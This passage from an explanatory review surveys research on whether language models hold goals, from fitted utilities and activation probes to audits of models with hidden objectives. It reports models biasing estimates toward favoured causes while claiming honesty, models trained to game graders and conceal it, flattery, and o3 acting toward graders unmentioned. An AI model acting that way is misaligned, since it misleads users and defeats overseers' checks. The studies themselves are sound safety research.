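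$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

The language model then chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\Phi(z)$, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Suppose cheese has a mean utility of 1, nuts 0.8 and water 0.5, each with a variance of 0.125. The denominator of $z$ is then 0.5, and the model chooses cheese over water with probability $\Phi(1) \approx 0.84$ and cheese over nuts with probability $\Phi(0.4) \approx 0.66$. If the variances are equal, these two probabilities imply that the model chooses nuts over water with probability $\Phi(0.6) \approx 0.73$. A set of 500 outcomes has 124,750 pairs but only 500 means and 500 variances, so most conceivable patterns of answers would fit badly. A good fit is therefore more informative here than it is for a utility function over histories, which can fit anything.

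The fit improved as models grew. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with 25% for random answers. The utilities that larger models assigned to lotteries were also closer to the lotteries' expected utilities, even when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election roughly matched the average utility over possible candidates.

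Mazeika and colleagues also looked for signs that models value some situations as means to others. In 20 small scenarios, they checked whether a model's utilities for two starting situations matched the chances that each would end well or badly. Larger models' utilities matched when the researchers assumed realistic chances, but not when they assumed, say, that hard work makes promotion less likely. A model might produce this pattern because it values hard work for the promotion it brings, or because it has learned from text that people approve of both. Controller B's cached values also reflect what tends to follow a turn, although B predicts nothing.

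When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Their preferences therefore extend beyond choices between A and B, but the test did not measure whether the models act on them.

### When the question changes

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that some of the main findings in "Utility Engineering" do not replicate when models can say they are indifferent. They also gave five leading models survey questions from 15 countries, varying the direction of the answer scale and whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. *Mind the Gap*, a January 2026 study of 24 models, similarly found that allowing neutral answers changes how well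 models' stated preferences match their choices.

Mazeika and colleagues had noticed that models sometimes pick "A" whichever outcome it stands for. They interpret this as a way for models to express indifference when the prompt doesn't let them say so, and they found that averaging over both orders of the options made the utilities fit much better. The interpretation is reasonable, but it does not answer Khan and colleagues' objection. If a model chooses one outcome nine times out of ten when it must choose, and says it is indifferent when it may, the forced choices have measured a real tendency. It is much less clear whether the model would do anything to bring about the outcome it favours.

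The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors to them or placed them after long software logs. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), paraphrasing usually made no difference either, but reordering the options substantially changed the choices of all six models. Answers to moral dilemmas can be more sensitive to wording. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) compared four versions of a prompt about sacrificing one person to save several, and found differences of 69 to 100 percentage points in how often OpenAI's models endorsed the sacrifice.

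More recent results on economic choices are mixed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applied six standard tests of consistent choice, including transitivity, and found that models respond to what is on a menu and not to its irrelevant features. But in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose the premium version of a product about three and a half times as often when the prompt called it a special treat rather than a normal purchase. This need not be inconsistent, because a model may regard the two as different outcomes, like Sen's dinner guest, who takes the medium apple only when a larger one is left. But it means that utilities fitted in one context may predict choices poorly in another.

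### From preferring an outcome to working for it

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first repeated the fitting procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese texts. In each prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a certain outcome if the model's piece won a competition. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. A panel of three other models compared the pieces without seeing the promises.

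If a model wanted the outcome and understood that good work would help bring it about, it should have written better. The table shows how often the first-named condition won, excluding ties.

| Comparison | Wins for the first |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class writer" (or translator) against "skilled" | 61.2% |
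| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

Promises of preferred outcomes made no reliable difference to the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while effort instructions improved it in 25. So the models were able to write better, and the judges were able to detect it. Promises of harmful outcomes did affect the work, but Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers probably train models to avoid, so the effect may be a learned reaction to harmful text.

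The experiment is strong evidence that fitted utilities do not predict effort in such tasks, but weaker evidence that the models have no goals. A model with goals might still work equally well for every sponsor, because it does not believe the sponsor is real or because training taught it to do so whoever benefits. In an earlier study of five models, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that preferences matched donation advice and refusal patterns but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

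However, preferences can affect what models do in other settings. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user asked for the most accurate figure but mentioned a bet in which an estimate above a threshold would send money to a good cause and one below it to a bad cause, or the other way round. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side of the threshold helped the good cause. In one case, the good cause would receive the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while insisting that its answer was honest.

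This resembles means-ends reasoning more closely than a ranking of outcomes does. A habit of giving low numbers cannot explain the bias, because the bias reverses when the experimenters reverse the terms of the bet. The model has to combine the prompt's description of what its answer will do with a valuation of the two causes. That valuation may not be the model's own. A Qwen model wrote in its reasoning that the user wanted the good cause to win, so it may have been trying to please the user.

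In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues also found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's result. One difference is that the model's own action settles the outcome in the giraffe bet and the transfer, whereas in the writing competition it can only improve its chances with a judge. Betley and colleagues also caution that many of the biases are small and that a model may act on a value in some contexts but not others.

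Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. When offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models picked the shorter one more often for tedious tasks, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. More capable models showed a stronger aversion to tedium and chose more consistently. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. These questions rated 310 Elo points below otherwise similar ones, meaning that a model would choose the similar question about 86% of the time.

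Unlike a choice between a kayak and less poverty, these choices have consequences for the model, but it may avoid sorting without predicting them. Stored scores like controller B's, with a low score for prompts about sorting, would produce the same aversion. An experimenter could test for prediction by announcing that the tasks have been swapped, so that choosing "metaphors" brings up the sorting task and choosing "sorting" brings up the metaphors task. A model that used predicted consequences to avoid the sorting task would then choose the option labelled "sorting".

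Preferences may also fail to carry over when other agents are involved. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave considerable weight to a partner's pay-off and to the environment when answering one-off questions. The weights inferred from their moves in strategic games were lower, and the weight on the environment was much lower.

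### A goal, knowledge of values, or a character

A model may rank outcomes consistently because it has a represented goal, and the valuation that orders its answers also guides its actions. Alternatively, it may have learned from text which outcomes people consider good. It could then rank a cure for a disease above a kayak just as it ranks Tokyo above Oslo by population, without being inclined to act on either ranking.

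There is good evidence that models know what people value. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models have utilities more similar to one another, and suggest that this is because they learn from much the same text. But knowing what people value does not rule out having a goal, since a model could learn the value of an outcome from text and then act on it.

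The ranking might also belong to a character the model is playing. When Mazeika and colleagues began their prompts with instructions such as "You are Joe Biden", a single model's utilities changed with the politician it was told to be. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. The helpful assistant that answers when the prompt assigns no role may be another character. If so, its consistency would show that the model plays it well, but not that the model would keep the same preferences in a different role.

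A character played by a model can still have a represented goal, just as a model can have one while following a request in its prompt. Playing a character therefore mainly affects how long a goal lasts and what sets it. The table shows how two changes could distinguish the possibilities.

| Change | Knowledge without a goal | Goal of the current character | Goal that outlasts the character |
|---|---|---|---|
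| A different action now leads to the preferred outcome | Actions don't follow the outcome | Actions follow the outcome | Actions follow the outcome |
| The prompt assigns a character with opposite preferences | Actions still don't follow the ranking | Actions follow the new ranking | Actions still favour the old outcome |

The giraffe bet already makes the first change. Experimenters could make the second by running the bet with a character who favours the bad cause. They would also need the forecast control that Schulz and Scheuber propose, because a model trained on text about such characters may be able to predict how they are expected to answer. It would also help if the model had to learn for itself how the actions affect the outcome, so that it couldn't take the answer from a familiar story.

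### What a probe for utilities adds

Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an outcome's fitted utility from the model's activations as it processed the outcome's description. In larger models, the probes accounted for the model's choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities. The information is therefore present before the model compares two options. But a network that represented only what people call good would also contain this information, and a probe may detect information that plays no part in the choice.

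In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted utilities to the choices Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B made between tasks from a pool of 6,000. They then trained a probe to predict these utilities from each model's activations at the end of the task description. On held-out tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. A probe trained on a separate text-encoding model, which represents what a task is about, predicted the utilities less well.

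They then told Gemma to play an evil character. For the ordinary assistant, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 below harmless ones on the same topics. For the evil character, it scored them 1.15 above. The text-encoder probe still scored harmful tasks lower for both, by 3.23 for the assistant and 1.01 for the evil character. So the signal in Gemma tracks how the current character values a task, not just what the task is or how people in general would judge it. Telling the model that it adores cheese also raised the scores of tasks about cheese, and its choices shifted correspondingly.

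The signal also affects choices. Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to Gemma's activations over the words of one task and subtracted it over the words of the other. The probability of choosing the first task ranged from about 1% to 99% depending on the sign, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. The same intervention did not work on Qwen, so the causal evidence comes from a single model.

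Different characters seem to share part of this mechanism. The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, yet the probe trained on the assistant predicted the evil character's utilities with a correlation of 0.24 when applied to that character's activations. But there was almost no transfer between Qwen's ordinary assistant and a version that further training had made sadistic. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign that all the characters share one underlying set of preferences.

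These results are evidence that a consistent ranking reflects more than knowledge of what people like. They show that one model computes a valuation that depends on its character and uses it to choose, but not that the model predicts what its choice will lead to. Controller B would also turn right if we raised its stored score for "right" from 0.5 to 2, and a probe could read that score perfectly. Stronger evidence of such prediction would be the model taking a new route to an outcome several steps away after we changed the value signal for that outcome.

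### Using ability towards a given goal

Most language-model agents receive their goals as instructions, and can fall short either because they lack an ability or because they do not use it. Tom Everitt and colleagues designed the score in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* to separate the two, and they estimate a model's abilities by testing it on subtasks. If $R$ is the model's average result, $R_0$ the result of random choices and $R_c$ the result it would get by fully using its abilities, the score is

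$$GD = \frac{R-R_0}{R_c-R_0}.$$

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from a set of three, four or five simulated blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The models could measure as often as they liked. In a separate test, they estimated the height of a single block. The researchers used the errors from that test to simulate which two blocks each model would pick if it estimated heights as carefully when building the tower.

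Suppose a model builds towers from two of four blocks. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. If the model measures the blocks accurately enough to build towers averaging 16.8 cm, but its towers average only 16.2 cm, its score is $(16.2 - 15)/(16.8 - 15) \approx 0.67$.

Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks, especially when they had to collect information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when building something than when measuring was its only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but then started building. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, which is taller than any block could be. For a 10 cm block, averaging nine readings would have cut the typical error from 1 cm to about 0.33 cm.

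Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. Several models used theirs fully when they already knew the blocks' heights and only had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height. In another task, the models had to build the two towers while the simulation replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text. GPT-4o was almost perfect at carrying out a given plan, but did no better than other models when it also had to make the plan. The models' ranking was similar across the tasks, which suggests the score measures a fairly general tendency. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

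A model may score low because it skips measurements to finish quickly, since developers often train models to be brief. It may also have failed to see that more measurements would help, although, judging by the logs, models nearly always understood the task. A high score does not establish that a model represents a goal. A fixed routine of measuring every block 20 times and stacking the two tallest would score well even if it had no representation of a tall tower.

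### Keeping a goal and choosing one

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied whether agents keep a goal over a long task. Four models managed a simulated share portfolio, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. The models then received emails and news articles that encouraged them to pursue the other goal, but were never told to change. The researchers measured drift as the fall in the share of the budget spent on suitable investments. If an agent spends 80% of its budget on low-emission companies without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

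When the goal was stated plainly, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift in every model. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. The pressure may have changed the other agents' goals, or they may have concluded that the fund's stakeholders now wanted something else.

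In another version, agents had to pursue profit to raise money and then switch to reducing emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more they drifted afterwards, by buying the wrong shares or failing to sell the ones they had. Arike and colleagues found evidence that models become more prone to repeating patterns as their context grows. This resembles the behaviour of Adams's overtrained rats, except that the repetition affects the model through its context rather than through changes to its weights. An agent's recent actions can therefore influence what it does next more than the goal stated at the top of its instructions.

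*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and language models choose their own goals in a game about alchemy. On each of 144 turns, players chose any one of six potions and tried to find its recipe. They then took a surprise test on all the recipes. The study included 175 people and 50 runs each of five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People gradually explored the potions and differed a good deal from one another. Most models either found one recipe and kept making that potion or performed surprisingly badly, with little variation between runs of the same model. Asking models to reason step by step, or to answer as if they were the students in the original experiment, brought only limited improvement.

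Making the same potion again is a sensible choice for an agent whose goal is to succeed on every turn, since nobody had told the players about the final test. A model would also do this if it were just continuing the pattern in its context, which contained all its earlier choices. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenters could announce halfway through that the familiar potion no longer counts as a success, and see whether the model chooses a different one on its next turn.

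## Maps, plans and values inside language-model agents

A language model can also steer a runner through a maze. Experimenters draw the maze in text characters, ask the model to reach the square marked G, and move the runner whenever the model replies "up", "down", "left" or "right". Unlike the Sokoban network, the model gets its goal from a sentence in its prompt and can write out its reasoning before it moves. We still need similar evidence about whether the model has a map, a plan or a valuation of its options, and whether these determine what it does.

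### A text maze with useless keys

Arghal and colleagues tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, a relatively small open-weight model from OpenAI, could reach a goal on grids 7 to 15 squares wide, ranging from open floors to dense mazes. The whole grid was visible to the model. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves were on a shortest route to the goal. This fell to 78.7% on the largest grids and 66.6% in the densest mazes.

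The researchers then reflected the grids, rotated them, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected performance. If the original goals had all been in the upper right, an agent that tended to move up and to the right would have done much worse after a rotation. But if the original grids already had goals in every direction, a rotation would help such an agent about as often as it hurt, leaving its average performance the same. A more sensitive test would check whether the model's individual moves rotate with the grid.

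The model also completed a task that needed an intermediate step, fetching the key to a locked door and reaching the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one of them passed over a useless key. The model collected that key 67.3% of the time. It might have favoured that side anyway, so the best comparison would be how often it took the same route with the key removed.

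Arghal and colleagues suggest that the instruction to reach the goal competes with an association from training, since keys usually help in games. That is plausible, but the prompt may have contributed too, because it explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before opening the door. If the experimenters kept this explanation but called the key a stone, they could see how much of the agent's attraction to the key depends on what the model learned about keys in training.

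### Reading the map

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model has an internal map by examining its activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. They trained a probe to predict from these activations and a square's coordinates whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A nonlinear probe was most accurate on 11 × 11 grids, where it labelled 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The researchers conclude that the model stores the map nonlinearly.

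The linear probe could hardly have succeeded, however the model stored the map. It gives each label $c$ a score of the form

$$s_c(x,y) = w_c \cdot h + u_c x + v_c y + b_c,$$

where $h$ is the model's activations and $x$ and $y$ are the coordinates. The term $w_c \cdot h$ is the same for every square of a grid, so it can make "goal" more likely everywhere but not at one square in particular. If the goal moves, the probe cannot follow it. A nonlinear probe can, because it can combine the activations with the coordinates.

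In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving their linear probe separate weights for each square. They used smaller grids (5 × 5 squares) in which the agent discovers obstacles as it goes. For the same model, GPT-OSS-20B, the probe correctly labelled 96.3% of squares as free, blocked or not yet seen, and got 72% of the maps entirely right. Always guessing the most common label for each square gets about 61% of squares right and no complete maps. A linear probe can therefore recover at least some of the model's information about its surroundings.

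The map that Arghal and colleagues decoded was imprecise. Their probe often labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal, although its top prediction was less than two squares from the true position on average, even on 15 × 15 grids. The probe was less accurate for walls than for goals.

### Bad moves on a bad map

Arghal and colleagues calculated the best moves on each decoded map, because a move that is wrong in the real grid may be sensible on an inaccurate map. On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers take this as evidence that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

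The figure should be read with some caution, because there are only four possible moves and often two of them are optimal, so a wrong move will sometimes be right on an inaccurate map by luck. On 7 × 7 grids, 48.3% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map, but 86.6% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right in the real grid. If the decoded map captured exactly how the model represented the grid, and the model acted on that representation, few moves would be wrong on the decoded map. The model evidently has better information about the grid than the probe recovers.

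Arghal and colleagues could fit more of the model's moves by allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal. On this measure, the decoded maps fit the moves better than the real grids did. But allowing more positions also makes more moves count as optimal, so the fit would have improved somewhat anyway.

They used activation patching to test whether the model uses the map. They made pairs of grids in which the agent or the goal stood in different places and no move was optimal in both, then copied activations from a run on one grid into a run on the other. They first copied one layer at a time, either over the text of the grid or over the markers that separate the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, where they had trained their probes. None of these 456 attempts changed the model's move. The move changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and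 only over the grid text or just before the answer.

Patching every layer over the grid text is much like giving the model the other grid, so it adds little to what we knew. The experiments therefore don't show that the decoded map guides the model's moves. They don't show that the map has no effect either, because after a patch to a single layer, the model can recover the original position from the unpatched layers or from the grid in its prompt. Fresh input from the board may have undone edits to the Sokoban network's target in the same way.

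### Reading the plan

Arghal and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the agent's next ten moves. The probe predicted all ten at once, so it could not use its guess about one move to work out the next. The best version got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards. By then the model had usually chosen a move in its written reasoning, so the probe was probably detecting that choice.

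The probe did worse on longer sequences. Before the reasoning, it got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases. Random guesses among four directions would succeed about 0.1% of the time, but someone who knew only that the goal lay up and to the right would guess between two directions at each step and succeed $(1/2)^5 \approx 3\%$ of the time. The result is therefore modest evidence that the model has a plan rather than a rough idea of where the goal is. Nobody has yet edited such a plan and watched the agent take the new route, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban.

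After reasoning, the model's activations contained less information about its surroundings. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75% to 60%, and sequences of five or more moves became harder to decode. Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning makes the activations represent less of the grid's layout and more of the next move. A researcher who looked for a map only at the moment of action might wrongly conclude that the model never had one.

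### Values that do not reach the choice

An agent with a good map still has to work out which move is best. Luo and colleagues tested whether models represent the value of each available action, and whether they choose accordingly. They studied GPT-OSS-20B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In their small grids, the value of a move was

$$V(s,a) = -d(s_a, g),$$

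where $s_a$ is the square that the move leads to and $d$ is the length of the shortest known route from there to the goal $g$. A linear probe learned to predict the values of all four moves from the activations at the end of the prompt.

Their other environment was WebShop, a simulated online shop in which an agent must find and buy a product that matches a description. The agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 depending on how well its purchase matches. The value of clicking on a product can't be read from a map, so the researchers estimated it by letting the model continue 40 times from each click and averaging the rewards. Given two products, the probe identified the one with the higher average about 80% of the time.

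The models often chose an action that the probe correctly rated as worse. The table is based on Luo and colleagues' figures and includes the results of steering, described below.

| Task and model | Model chose a worse action | Probe was right in those cases | Success or reward without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6% | 99% | 14% | 30% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 37.7% | 99% | 58% | 64% |
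| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 35.8% | 96% | 59% | 68% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 51.3% | 86% | 0.473 | 0.501 |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 44.8% | 89% | 0.417 | 0.458 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 50.1% | 79% | 0.358 | 0.452 |

The models often went back and forth between the same squares. In the grid, the smaller Qwen model did this at some point in 81% of its runs, although its prompt listed every obstacle it had found. The WebShop errors may be less serious than they look, because the comparisons involved products the model was inclined to click on, and some of these differed little in value.

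A probe can also do some of the arithmetic itself. Suppose the goal is three squares to the right of the runner and one square up. A linear probe could subtract the runner's coordinates from the goal's, score right at 3, up at 1, down at −1 and left at −3, and so pick a good move even if the model had stored only the two positions. But Luo and colleagues' probes also did well when an obstacle forced a detour, where subtraction fails. Other probes estimated the remaining distance from every square of the grid, including squares that required a detour. Those estimates are harder to explain as the probe's own arithmetic.

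A represented goal has to cause the agent's action, so a value that the agent computes but does not act on does not count. When a model chose the worse move, it resembles Shah's imaginary agent that ignores its own predictions, or the chess network whose last layers discard the winning move. Even when the model chose the better move, it may have done so for some reason other than the value it computed.

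### Steering towards the better action

To test whether the decoded values guide the choice, Luo and colleagues first pushed the activations along the direction that the probe used to read value, which had little effect. They then tried a direction based on how the activations normally change. In the grid, they compared pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one square was blocked. For each pair $i$, they recorded the change in the decoded values, $\Delta v_i$, and in the activations, $\Delta h_i$, and found the matrix $B$ that minimises

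$$\sum_i \lVert \Delta h_i - B\,\Delta v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert B \rVert^2.$$

The last term keeps the entries of $B$ small. To raise the value the model assigned to one action and lower the value it assigned to another, the intervention multiplied the desired change in values by $B$ and added the result to the activations. In the later layers, this shifted the model's preferences towards the action whose value was raised more consistently than the probe's own direction did. Random directions of the same size did not reproduce the pattern.

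They then used the probe to choose an action at each decision and pushed the model towards it along the new direction. Results improved in all six combinations of task and model. The largest gain in WebShop was for Qwen2.5-32B, whose average reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452 over 454 episodes. Each model was tested on only 100 mazes in the grid task, so an increase from 59 successes to 68 could be partly luck. Some of the grid improvement may also have come from disrupting loops, which almost any push might do. Loops cannot explain much of the WebShop result, because only 2% of the larger Qwen model's episodes contained one to begin with.

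The steering result complicates the idea that the models represent values without using them. The activation changes that normally accompany a difference in value influence the choice, so value may already affect the model's choices, but too weakly to outweigh other influences. However, Luo and colleagues' method cannot isolate value, because when a square becomes blocked, the activations also change in response to the obstacle. Adding that change back may make the model act as if a wall were there, without comparing values. During steering, the probe also makes the comparison, and the researchers feed the result back into the network. The improvement shows that the information was useful, but not that the model would have used it this way unaided.

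Value signals also appear in language models outside such tasks. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a small set of neurons whose activity predicts how well the model's current line of reasoning will turn out, and others that track how this expectation changes from step to step. Intervention experiments support the claim that these neurons are specifically related to reward. But to choose an action using these predictions, the model would have to compare them across different actions. Even without that comparison, the neurons are useful as a measure of the model's confidence.

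### Choosing the rhyme first

Poetry provides stronger evidence that a model can select a result and then work towards it. A model completing a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" could improvise the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and build the line around it (*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, 2025).

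In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". They broke the model's activity down into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model prepared for "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, they inserted a feature for an unrelated word at the line break, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, though their method may have missed some.

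*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines latent planning by two conditions. An internal state must cause the model to produce a particular word or idea later on, and must cause it to write a context that makes room for that word or idea. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but this does not help it choose the next word, "is", so it meets only the first condition. Writing towards a chosen word is close to means-ends reasoning, because the model selects its next words partly for what they lead to.

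In Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test, a model has to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" instead of "a", it has to anticipate "accountant". Of the five sizes of Qwen-3 whose internal features they examined, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. When they removed the features for the planned word, models that had succeeded became less likely to write "an". When they made those features five times as strong, models that had failed often switched to "an". The effect was much weaker when they held the rest of the network's features fixed, so much of the influence passes through intermediate steps rather than directly raising the probability of "an".

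The same models seldom planned far ahead in couplets, even when they found a rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) explain how a model can rhyme without planning far ahead. They studied three families of open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. But when Ma and Rui replaced the activations there with those from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme often, in up to 63% of attempts. The other models kept attending to the last word of the first line as they wrote, so they didn't need a stored rhyme. Similarly, a maze agent with the grid in its prompt may not need a stored map.

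Ma and Rui traced most of Gemma's effect to five attention heads, the components that move information between words. When they changed the rhyme information these heads carried to the line break, the rhyme shifted in 57% of attempts, about 90% of the effect of replacing all the activity there. They used only five pairs of prompts for these experiments, so the percentages are rough.

Researchers disagree about how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering can change both the rhyme and the words before it in 23 open-weight models, some with as few as a billion parameters. This may be compatible with the other results. Steering tests whether a model can write towards a target it is given, while patching the line break tests whether the model was relying on a target stored there. Hanna and Ameisen also got Qwen models to plan in prose by steering them towards a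 word.

### Audits with a known answer

When a probe suggests that a model has a plan or a goal, researchers usually have no known answer to check it against. To create a model with a known objective, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model in 2025 to exploit flaws in how its answers are scored, and then to conceal that objective. Part of the training used documents about what scoring systems reward, much like those Højmark and colleagues used. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model, and three found it.

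The same people can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and used 56 models instead of one. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or arguing against particular AI laws. The researchers taught the behaviours with either example conversations or documents describing them, then trained the models not to confess. The investigator made ten guesses after examining each model, and succeeded if one was right.

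The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary conversation alone. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58%. It used another model to write many varied openings, which the tested model continued as plain text. Methods that examine activations helped less. They helped somewhat with models that had learned from documents, but on average they made results worse for the models trained more thoroughly not to confess. One reason is that the investigator sometimes failed to interpret what it found. In a model that cheats on programming tests, one tool picked out features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

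These audits test whether an investigator can find out what researchers trained into a model, not whether the model represents it as a goal. One of the 14 behaviours is getting steadily more cheerful during a conversation, which a model could do from habit. Even a model trained to make users emotionally attached might have learned a set of warm phrases instead of learning to predict which replies will create attachment. Knowing how a model was trained does not establish which internal process the training produced, as was also true of the networks that Xu and Rivera labelled by their rewards. The audited models would still be good subjects for a devaluation test, because researchers already know which outcome to change.

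### Where the goal sits

A language-model agent's goal might come from its prompt, its written reasoning, its activations or its weights, and each possibility needs a different test. The maze runner's goal comes mainly from the prompt. We can test such a goal by changing the request partway through the task, as in the flight-booking example. Editing the agent's activations is a less reliable test because the agent can reread the original request. If the goal depends on the prompt, a good result with one prompt is weak evidence of what the agent will pursue with another.

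A model may also give itself a goal in its written reasoning, such as "first get the key". Experimenters can replace that sentence, let the model continue, and see whether it goes somewhere else. If it still fetches the key, the sentence probably didn't guide it. Reading the reasoning alone can miss a goal. In tests of two versions of o3, Højmark and colleagues found that the models reasoned about their graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in some transcripts the models took such an action without mentioning the grader.

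Researchers can search a model's activations for goals it does not write down. Højmark and colleagues cite findings from Anthropic on two of its models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor detected signs that the model was aware of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, steering against the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is evidence that the model used the representation, but the representation could have been a belief about how its work would be judged, used to pursue some other goal. Researchers would need a devaluation test to show that approval was the goal.

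Goals in the weights are the hardest to test because they can affect behaviour under many prompts but may appear only under some of them. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations. One of the AuditBench behaviours is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary conversation. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it discovered the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one such model and 14 of 16 on another. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew what to try.

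A prompt that sets up a conflict between two possible goals may not reveal which one is in the weights. When Højmark and colleagues set graders' preferences against users' preferences, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and sided with the users. An experimenter who saw only the answer would have taken it as evidence that the model wanted to please users. Training on invented documents reduces this risk but requires access to the weights, and comparing versions of o3 required the developer's saved copies. Outside researchers rarely have either for the most capable models.
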